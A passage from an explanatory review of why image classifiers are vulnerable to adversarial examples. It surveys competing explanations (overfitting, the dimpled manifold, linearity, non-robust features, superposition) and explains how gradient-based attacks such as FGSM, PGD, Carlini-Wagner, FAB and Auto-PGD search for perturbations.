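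Regularisation works here because it acts on pixels that have not been rescaled. In the two-number example, a penalty on k² would push k to zero, since a nonzero k brings no benefit. But if x₂ is first multiplied by 1,000, as preprocessing often does to give every input the same spread, a weight of only 0.01 on the rescaled input is equivalent to k = 10, and the penalty on it is negligible. Tanay and Griffin saw this on MNIST. After they rescaled each pixel, a regularised SVM had a test error of only 1.2% but an angle of about 86°, so a small test error does not imply a small tilt.

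They guessed that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same effect. Their evidence, that the perturbations look alike, is weak. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) added the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### Errors on the data distribution itself

A tilted decision boundary leaves a classifier vulnerable to inputs just outside the data. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*) tested whether an attacker has to leave the data distribution. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere the point came from.

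A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million fresh points, made no errors on 20 million more. The attack on it used PGD but rescaled the point to its original radius after every step, so each candidate was on the correct sphere, had an unambiguous true class and was as likely to occur as any test point. The attack still found errors, at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

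This rules out overfitting in the sense of a gap between training and test error. The errors lay on the data distribution, but far from the training points. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart, the smallest of about 50 million distances. A test point's nearest neighbour among the roughly 25 million training points on its sphere should therefore be about as far away.

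A simpler network, with squares in place of ReLUs, shows how such errors escape notice. In suitably rotated coordinates z₁ to z₅₀₀, its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

> α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on one million points, the network made no errors on 20 million samples, yet well over half of its αs were outside this range. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the αs. A random point spreads the weight over all 500 αs, so those that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker moves the point towards the directions in which α is above 1.

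With 50 million training points, the same network got every α right, so more data removed the problem. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps, even as the average test loss fell. The average loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and a few bad directions barely raise it.

They proved that on this dataset even a small error rate forces errors to be nearby. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

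> Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the bound is 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall to about 1.7 in a million. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a set of errors packed tightly around one pole comes near most points. Sixty trained networks, with three architectures and five training-set sizes, came close to the bound.

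On MNIST, unlike on the spheres, an ordinary convolutional network was more fragile than its test error required. The network had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors were at an average distance of 1.3. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covered more of the data, 1%, but was 6.59 away from the average image. Fragility is also avoidable on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between points gives an almost perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. Points on the inner sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart, and points on the outer sphere are farther from all other points.

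### The dimpled manifold

Researchers think natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) describe how a decision boundary might develop around this surface. In the first phase of training, the boundary moves close to the whole manifold. In the second, slower phase, it bends slightly to one side or the other at each cluster of training images, forming shallow dimples that put the images on the correct side.

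In a simplified picture, the images are dots on a sheet of paper floating in a room, with cats and dogs mixed across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the boundary becomes a second sheet almost touching the first, passing just below the cats and just above the dogs, rather than forming vertical walls between them. If the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples in the boundary are enough to fit the labels. An attacker then needs only a short vertical step to cross it. The step looks like noise because it is roughly at right angles to every direction that would turn a cat into a realistic dog.

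They watched both phases directly in small networks, with data on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, which fits the model but doesn't show that the boundary has dimples.

For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then split adversarial perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and also ran attacks restricted to one kind of direction or the other.

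| Measurement by Shamir and colleagues | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a random perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| The same ratio for an adversarial perturbation | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance without restriction | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Distance needed off the manifold ÷ distance without restriction | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

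The experiments show that attacks leave the manifold, but not that training made the boundary stay close to it. Random perturbations are also mostly off the manifold (first row), because nearly all directions are. Only on CIFAR-10 did the adversarial perturbations avoid the manifold more than random ones did. Attacks confined to the manifold had to go about four to six times as far, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears, because the distances in the lower rows follow almost entirely from the second row. If the score is roughly linear near the image, an attacker confined to the manifold must go farther by the ratio in that row.

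The approximation is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report that the autoencoder's version of a CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 away from the original on average, while the attack could move the image by at most 0.5. Even so, perturbations restricted to directions along the manifold changed images in meaningful ways, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2 or colouring an aeroplane like a bird.

The model offers a geometric interpretation of the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on attacked images with the wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary lies a distance ε below the cat images. The attack moves each cat image down by 2ε, and the new training set labels it a dog. The new network must place its boundary above these shifted images. If it places the boundary ε above them, the boundary matches the first network's, and unaltered cats fall on the cat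 side. Shamir and colleagues left open why one adversarial example so often fools networks with different architectures and training data.

### Attacks on and off the manifold

Other experiments also show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but their results differ on how much this explains. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that unrestricted adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that others lie on it. It treats these on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker has searched for, so anything that improves test accuracy should also reduce them. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the manifold in those experiments came from a VAE-GAN, a type of image generator.

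*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that two kinds of approximately on-manifold attack succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. This seems to conflict with the much longer distances that Shamir and colleagues measured. The two papers approximated the manifold in different ways, and neither approximation can be checked because the true manifold of natural images is unknown. We can be certain that an error is on-manifold only in artificial cases such as the spheres.

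Recent work mostly supports the off-manifold picture. *GeoDetect* (2026) examined the embeddings, or lists of numbers, that represent images in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Adversarial embeddings had more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that unrestricted attacks come to exploit quirks of the attacked network that other networks don't share, and proposes resizing the image or reducing its colour depth to bring the attack back towards the data manifold. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) argues that adversarial examples are fragile because they lie close to a decision boundary. That fits every account, since an attack that stops at the first wrong label ends next to a boundary wherever the boundary is.

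Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of input space a network assigns to each class. They started from pure noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class by the same measure. CLIP gave similar results for a caption of random letters and for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions tended to be more robust.

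No training image resembles these noise images, so the network's confidence about them is extrapolation. The count of dimensions is weaker evidence than it looks, because uniform noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. A high count may mean only that the gradient had to change the noise very little. The toy model, which treats a class region as a random ellipsoid, also gives a larger distance than the usual perturbation budget allows. When the ellipsoid has as many dimensions as the image space, the expected squared distance from a random image is about 50, which is an L2 distance of about 7. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74.

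### Linear regions around training points

The density of linear regions shows how a network behaves near its training data. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimated this density by placing 50 points around each image, a short step each way along 25 random perpendicular directions. They counted the ReLUs that were on at some of these points and off at others. A high count means that many boundaries between linear regions pass close to the image.

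In most of their networks, the count first fell, then rose until the network had fitted the training set, and much later fell again. During the last phase, the boundaries between linear regions moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary. The networks became robust at about the same time, although nobody had trained them on adversarial examples. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 started to classify attacked images correctly after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it did almost as well on them as on ordinary test images. Improvement that comes long after training error has reached zero is called grokking.

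If this is right, fitting every training label is not harmful in itself, and stopping training early can reduce robustness when the labels are correct. When Humayun and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled digits, adding more such digits delayed the last phase, whereas adding correctly labelled digits made the networks robust sooner.

The measured robust accuracy may be far too high, because the attack was PGD with only ten steps, or 100 on MNIST. After such long training, the loss on correctly classified images can also become so flat that its gradient gives an attack little guidance. Using a much stronger set of attacks, Salvatore and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The late gain also disappeared, or came much later, with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Humayun and colleagues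 showed that batch normalisation pulls the boundaries of linear regions towards the training data.

Large linear regions do not guarantee robustness either. The tilted classifier with weights (1, 10) has a single linear region covering all of input space, but it is still fragile because the distance to the decision boundary depends on the margin and the slope. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes the theory of how these regions move during training as an unresolved challenge even for shallow networks.

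### Fitted or unconstrained?

The best evidence that adversarial inputs lie in fitted regions comes from experiments that changed the training data or how closely the classifier fitted it. Tanay and Griffin's SVM became fragile when it fitted the corrupted images, and its boundary tilted only along directions in which the training data varied. Adversarial examples also transferred far better between networks that shared a training set, which accidents of extrapolation would not explain. The label-noise theorems also support this explanation, but mainly for data with many wrong labels.

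The spheres experiment gives the clearest evidence that adversarial inputs lie in regions the training data doesn't constrain, because the errors were far from every training point and the simpler network stopped making them when it had more training data. Confident answers to noise images and meaningless captions also support this account, although a small change to a photograph would not produce such inputs.

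The fact that an adversarial example lies off the data manifold is not evidence for or against overfitting. Most randomly perturbed images lie off the manifold too. And if training images bend the decision boundary around themselves, as in the dimpled manifold model, they also affect the boundary off the manifold, so an error there may still result from fitting the training data.

Neither account easily explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate data. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares overfitted networks to hastily written programs, which have bugs in whatever cases the tests didn't cover, and points out that separately written programs would be unlikely to have the same bugs.

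## Explanations that do not rest on overfitting

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, even those with different architectures or training data. Overfitting does not easily explain this transfer, because networks trained on separate images would overfit in different ways.

How often adversarial examples transfer between networks depends on the size of the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and found high transfer rates only after enlarging the perturbations. At the original size, about 0.06 per pixel, only 5.1% to 8.2% of the examples fooled a network trained on the other half, while random noise of that size caused errors on 2.2% to 2.6% of images. At 0.1 per pixel, between 22% and 50% of the adversarial examples transferred. A perturbation that only just crosses one network's decision boundary may stop short of another's,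 even if both boundaries lie in the same direction.

Their results also include a fragile linear classifier that had hardly overfitted. It had only 7,850 parameters and misclassified 6.7% of training images and 7.4% of test images. An average perturbation of 0.062 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. A network with two hidden layers that fitted every training label required almost the same perturbation, 0.058. Penalizing the linear classifier's weights much more heavily raised the required perturbation to 0.14, but also raised test error to 20%.

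### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. As with any linear classifier, an attacker who moves all n inputs by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image with weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is

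> 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

> √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The aligned perturbation is √3,072, or about 55, times as effective as the random one, even though it changes no pixel by more. This explains why networks classify images correctly under heavy noise but fail under a faint adversarial change, and why training on noisy images gives little protection. In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples with the same per-pixel limit, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

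The argument applies to a deep network only if the network is nearly linear over the distance the attacker moves. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it usually is, because designers choose components such as ReLUs that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. Part of their evidence is the 89.4% error rate, which the attack achieved with a single step based on a linear approximation of the loss. When they moved an image steadily in the direction of such a step, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances, which would not happen if errors were confined to tiny pockets.

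On this view, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier, whose weights change little from one training set to another. If so, different networks should give the same wrong label, which overfitting gives no reason to expect. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by attacking a deep network on MNIST and passing the examples to two simpler models. When both the deep network and a linear classifier were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives confident answers only near certain stored points, the figure was 54.3%.

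The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the linear account, but even the RBF network's 54.3% is well above the roughly 11% expected from guessing among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, though they concede that linearity doesn't explain all the errors that transfer. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so very different classifiers confuse the same pairs.

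They also tested whether vulnerability comes from quirks of individual networks, which averaging should remove. They trained twelve networks from different random seeds and averaged their outputs. An attack on the average caused errors on 91.1% of images, and examples designed for only one of the networks caused the average to err 87.9% of the time. Quirks caused by the random starting weights therefore can't explain most of these errors. But the networks shared a training set, so the result provides little evidence about quirks of the data.

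Linearity and high dimension are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. The regularised SVM that Tanay and Griffin trained on half-noise images was linear and had 10,000 inputs, yet an attacker had to turn half the image grey to change its answer. The formula εmn also exaggerates the role of dimension. Suppose we double an image's width and height by replacing each pixel with four copies, and give every copy the original weight. The attack shifts the score by four times as much, but the unperturbed image's score is also four times as large, so the attack is no more effective. Vulnerability depends on how large the weights are relative to the margin, and the linear account doesn't explain why training produces weights that are too large.

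### Fragile patterns that predict the class

Changing the training images can make a network of the same design robust. Ilyas and colleagues showed this by building a training set with the help of a robust, adversarially trained network. For each original image, they altered an unrelated image until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original, then gave the altered image the original's label. Patterns that the robust network ignored still came from the unrelated image, so they carried no information about the label.

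Ordinary training on these images produced networks that were accurate on the original test set and fairly robust. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, the new networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no component of standard training, such as the architecture or gradient descent, makes networks fragile on every dataset. This is evidence against linearity as a complete explanation, because the robust networks were built from the same nearly linear parts.

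Ilyas and colleagues traced the difference to non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Such patterns can make even the most accurate possible classifier fragile. Suppose two classes are equally common and there are two independent, normally distributed inputs. The first has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score

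> x₁ + 40x₂

and picks the class by the sign. It is right 98.7% of the time. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can shift the score by 8, and the average score for the positive class is only 5, so accuracy under attack is about 9%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time without an attack and 79% of the time with one.

This boundary is steeply tilted, but unlimited training data would produce the same classifier, so there is no overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues analysed the general version of this problem and found that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance measure that limits the attacker and the one implied by how the data vary.

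### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real attacks exploit such patterns by training new networks on relabelled adversarial examples alone. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each class to another. They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it as that class. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

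The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture of a dog may have the label "cat". The new network still classified 63.3% of test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing.

The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call test dogs cats and get them wrong. Random targets don't penalise learning from visible shapes in this way, and the attack may also add faint traces of the target's ordinary appearance. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured these traces by training a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the test set after training on the random-target images, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-rule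 images. The fixed rule's 43.7% therefore can't be due to these traces.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the new network might be copying the old one, since the old network had in effect chosen the labels. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and kept its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained only on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In a second experiment, he gave random labels to 32 points in a plane, fitted a small network to them, and trained another on adversarial examples for the first. The second network recovered 23 of the 32 original labels, while guessing would recover about 16.

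The random labels contained no real pattern, so a network can learn something about another network's answers from adversarial examples even when there is no predictive feature to pass on. But the plane has only two dimensions, so a few dozen points cover much of it. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that their experiment copies features from one network to the next, but argue that copying gives good accuracy on new images only if the features are useful. They add that if labels consistent with the first network were enough, any successful attack should work equally well in the experiment, but one attack did not.

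### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

To avoid the patterns that networks share, Nakkiran used a version of PGD that also keeps the loss for the true class low on ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random weights. The resulting images fool the attacked network but not the other ten. He then tested whether these images fooled a newly trained network, and whether another new network could learn from them under the fixed-rule procedure. All the networks were ResNet18s.

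| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a new network | Trained on the examples: accuracy on true labels | Trained on the examples: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

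The shifted labels in the last column rename every class according to the fixed rule. A high score there means that the new network learned from the visible contents of the images rather than from the perturbations, as happened with Nakkiran's attack. Even with PGD, the network trained on the L∞ version learned the visible contents better than the hidden patterns.

Engstrom and colleagues answer that repairing a network's accidental errors would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer. In the original experiments, they trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The more an architecture learned from these images, the more often the attacked network's adversarial examples fooled it. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, since they don't transfer and networks learn nothing useful from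 them.

This answer is a persuasive explanation of transfer. But Nakkiran's attack succeeded almost as often as PGD within the same budget, so most images have both kinds of adversarial example within that budget. Because the budget was fixed, the comparison doesn't show which kind is closer to the original image.

His examples are also not good evidence for overfitting. The new networks had the same training set as the attacked one, including any wrong labels, so they should have fitted many of the same quirks. An attack that exploited those quirks should have transferred to some extent. Examples that fail on nearly every retrained network look more like products of randomness in training, in directions that the data did not constrain.

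He gives a separate example in which overfitting does cause adversarial examples. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes and withstand L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. But a ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The network was robust when he stopped training after one epoch. Engstrom and colleagues note that it is also robust when trained without label noise.

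Closeness to mislabelled images can't explain this fragility. Each image has 3,072 noisy pixels, so even two images of the same colour nearly always differ by about 0.19 in at least one pixel, far more than the attacker's change of 0.01. But fitting wrong labels can make a model fragile even far from the mislabelled points, as fitting noisy training values can in linear regression.

### More concepts than dimensions

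The features account treats fragile patterns as a property of the data, while the superposition account attributes the weakness to how the network stores what it has learned. If each concept is a direction in a layer's activations and there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one concept disturbs others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, which contain few concepts at once, but an attacker can combine many small effects.

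Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in a paper first titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. The inputs form k groups, one per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the inputs into m hidden values by a matrix W, where m is less than k. It then computes the score of each class c as the dot product of these values with a vector u_c. A perturbation δ changes the lead of class b over class a by (u_b − u_a)·Wδ. For a given L2 length, this is largest when

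> δ ∝ Wᵀ(u_b − u_a)

The attacker should therefore change each input according to how well its direction in the hidden layer lines up with u_b − u_a, even if the input belongs to neither class.

Suppose there are two hidden values and three classes, and each input points in the direction of its class. Class 1 has direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and class 3 has (1, −1)/√2. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker wants to move the hidden values along (−1, 1). Lowering the evidence for class 3 by √2 moves them by (−1, 1), and so does lowering the evidence for class 1 by 1 and raising the evidence for class 2 by 1. But lowering the evidence for class 3 doesn't change the correct answer, because the inputs for class 1 still have the largest sum. If the direction of class 3 were (1, 1)/√2 instead, changing its inputs would not help the attacker.

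Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare actual attacks with the predicted perturbation. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. For PGD, it was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. They also tried two attacks that do not use the network's gradients, with a smaller budget. With 90 classes, SPSA, which estimates slopes from the network's outputs, scored 0.79, and Square Attack, a random search, scored 0.55, compared with 0.97 for PGD in the same test.

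The close match for PGD is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network in the main experiments is linear and its gradient points almost exactly along the predicted direction with or without superposition. The experiments that varied the amount of crowding are more informative. With as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With two hidden dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

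This account also leads to a prediction about transfer that does not follow from overfitting. If two networks arrange their concepts in the same way, up to a rotation, the best attack on one is also the best attack on the other. Correlations in the data should make a shared arrangement more likely, because networks tend to keep concepts that often occur together from interfering. Stevinson and colleagues found that 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on uncorrelated inputs, compared with 33% when the inputs were correlated in pairs and 98% when the correlations linked all the classes in a ring.

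The evidence from photographs is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a narrow layer near its end on CIFAR-10. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, so removing most of the interference in that layer barely made the network more robust. They describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

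### Changing a few inputs by any amount

All the accounts so far concern small changes to many coordinates of an input. An attacker can instead make large changes to a few coordinates, and the number changed is called the Hamming distance, or L0. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that for a ReLU network with m classes, changing about m coordinates of any input should be enough to make the network assign it to any chosen class.

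The argument relies on the network's linear regions. The attacker chooses m inputs to change and freezes the rest. Within one linear region, an m × m matrix then describes how the m free inputs affect the m scores. If the matrix is invertible, the attacker can move the scores in any direction. To turn a 7 into a 3, the attacker moves the 7's scores towards those of a real 3, following the path the scores would take if the whole image changed gradually into that 3. At each boundary between linear regions, the attacker recomputes the matrix and continues. The same m inputs change at every step, so the Hamming distance stays at most m.

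The path can get stuck if crossing a boundary changes the matrix so that the required direction leads straight back across it. Letting one more input change usually prevents this. On MNIST, which has ten classes, Shamir and colleagues allowed changes only to the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. They turned a 7 into every other digit, reproducing all ten target scores, but failed when they allowed only ten pixels.

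The number of inputs an attacker must change depends on the number of classes, not on the training data or how well the network fitted them. Cleaner labels and more data should therefore make no difference, and Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training not to help either. But their argument allows pixels to take any value, including values far darker than black or brighter than white. It also fails for L2, where the total size of the change can grow with every step. It explains why an attacker needs to control so few inputs, but not why changes too faint to see can fool a network.

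### Where the explanations overlap

The linearity and non-robust features explanations are compatible because they explain different things. In the example with the score x₁ + 40x₂, the attack works because the score is linear, and x₂ has a weight of 40 because it predicts the class. Stevinson and colleagues likewise describe their account as a refinement of the linearity explanation, in which superposition determines which directions are sensitive.

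The features and superposition accounts differ on what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a pattern's robustness depends on the data and the perturbations allowed, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what else shares its dimensions. Changing the data or the network while holding the other fixed can separate the two accounts. On CIFAR-10, changing the data made networks of the same design considerably more robust, whereas widening the last layers hardly helped. This favours the features account for ordinary image classifiers, although interference in earlier layers may still matter.

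*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that networks entangle non-robust features with robust ones, so a perturbation that looks like noise to a person can still act on features with a recognisable meaning.

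## How gradient-based attacks search, and where they get stuck

Nearly all the attacks in the experiments so far follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input number. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute all 3,072 rates for a CIFAR-10 image, so each step takes little computation. But these rates are accurate only near the current input, so an attack that relies on them can stop far from the best perturbation or find no perturbation that works.

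### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used. It replaces the loss with a linear approximation, L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient. Under an L∞ budget, the perturbation that raises this approximation most moves every number by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

This is the best attack on a two-class linear classifier, but in a deep network the slopes may change before the attack has gone the full distance.

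PGD therefore takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

> xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. Under L∞, Π clips each number to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. Under L2, the attack steps a distance α along the gradient itself and shortens the total perturbation if it exceeds ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a number can cross its whole allowed range in eight steps, so later steps can reverse earlier ones. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

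### Searching for the nearest failure

Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2017, has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The condition that the label must change is awkward to enforce, so the attack replaces it with a penalty:

> minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, margin(x + δ))

While the network still classifies the image correctly, each step of gradient descent changes δ by

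> −η · (2δ + c · ∇margin(x + δ))

where η is the step size. The first term pulls the image back towards the original and the second pushes it towards the decision boundary. Once the label has changed, only the pull remains.

The result depends on c. Suppose the margin starts at 1.2 and falls by 10 per unit of L2 distance, so the minimum distortion is 0.12. With c = 0.02, the objective is lowest at a distance of 0.1, where the attack fails because the margin is still 0.2. For any c above 0.024, the objective is lowest at exactly 0.12. The threshold differs from image to image, so the attack tries several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that penalty methods may return a point that does not satisfy the original condition.

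The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) follows the decision boundary instead. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the boundary between the correct class y and each rival l by a flat surface. The distance from the current point to that surface is

> |f_l − f_y| / ‖∇f_l − ∇f_y‖_q

where f is a class score and q is 1 for L∞, 2 for L2 and ∞ for L1. FAB picks the rival with the nearest surface. It then finds two points on that surface, the one nearest to the current image and the one nearest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of them, overshooting slightly to help it cross the real boundary. An earlier attack, DeepFool, aims only for the surface point nearest to the current image, so it reaches the boundary quickly but has no reason to end up near the original.

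Whenever FAB finds a misclassified image, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, which lets it follow the boundary to points closer to the original. A short search along the line from the best result to the original then reduces the perturbation further. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change its path. One run also estimates robust accuracy at every budget, while PGD needs a separate run for each.

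### Local minima and random restarts

The margin can have many local minima, points from which every small change increases the margin. An attack that reaches one with a positive margin has failed, even if an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget. Attackers usually respond by running the attack again from another random point.

Restarts can become almost useless in high dimensions. Suppose an attack succeeds only if each of k coordinates starts in a favourable 30% of its range. If the coordinates are independent, one restart succeeds with probability 0.3ᵏ. For five coordinates, the attacker needs about 400 restarts on average. For twenty, the probability is

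> 0.3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹

or one success in about 29 billion restarts. This is only an illustration. The gradient can carry a coordinate to a good value from an unfavourable start, so the set of starting points that lead to success, called a basin, is often far larger.

Mądry and colleagues found evidence of this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their loss values were very similar, with no outliers. A few restarts would therefore have found nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out a much better maximum with a tiny basin. If its basin were as small as the one in the twenty-coordinate example, 100,000 restarts would almost certainly miss it.

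Similar loss values also don't guarantee similar robust accuracy, because cross-entropy is only a stand-in for the margin. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, but a later gradient attack with a different loss lowered it to 44.28%.

### Step size and stopping time

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced that later attack, Auto-PGD, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress unless the steps are very small, and that very small steps give no better final result. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and then shortens them. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised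 the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the networks where it did worse had misleading gradients, and extremely long steps worked best on those.

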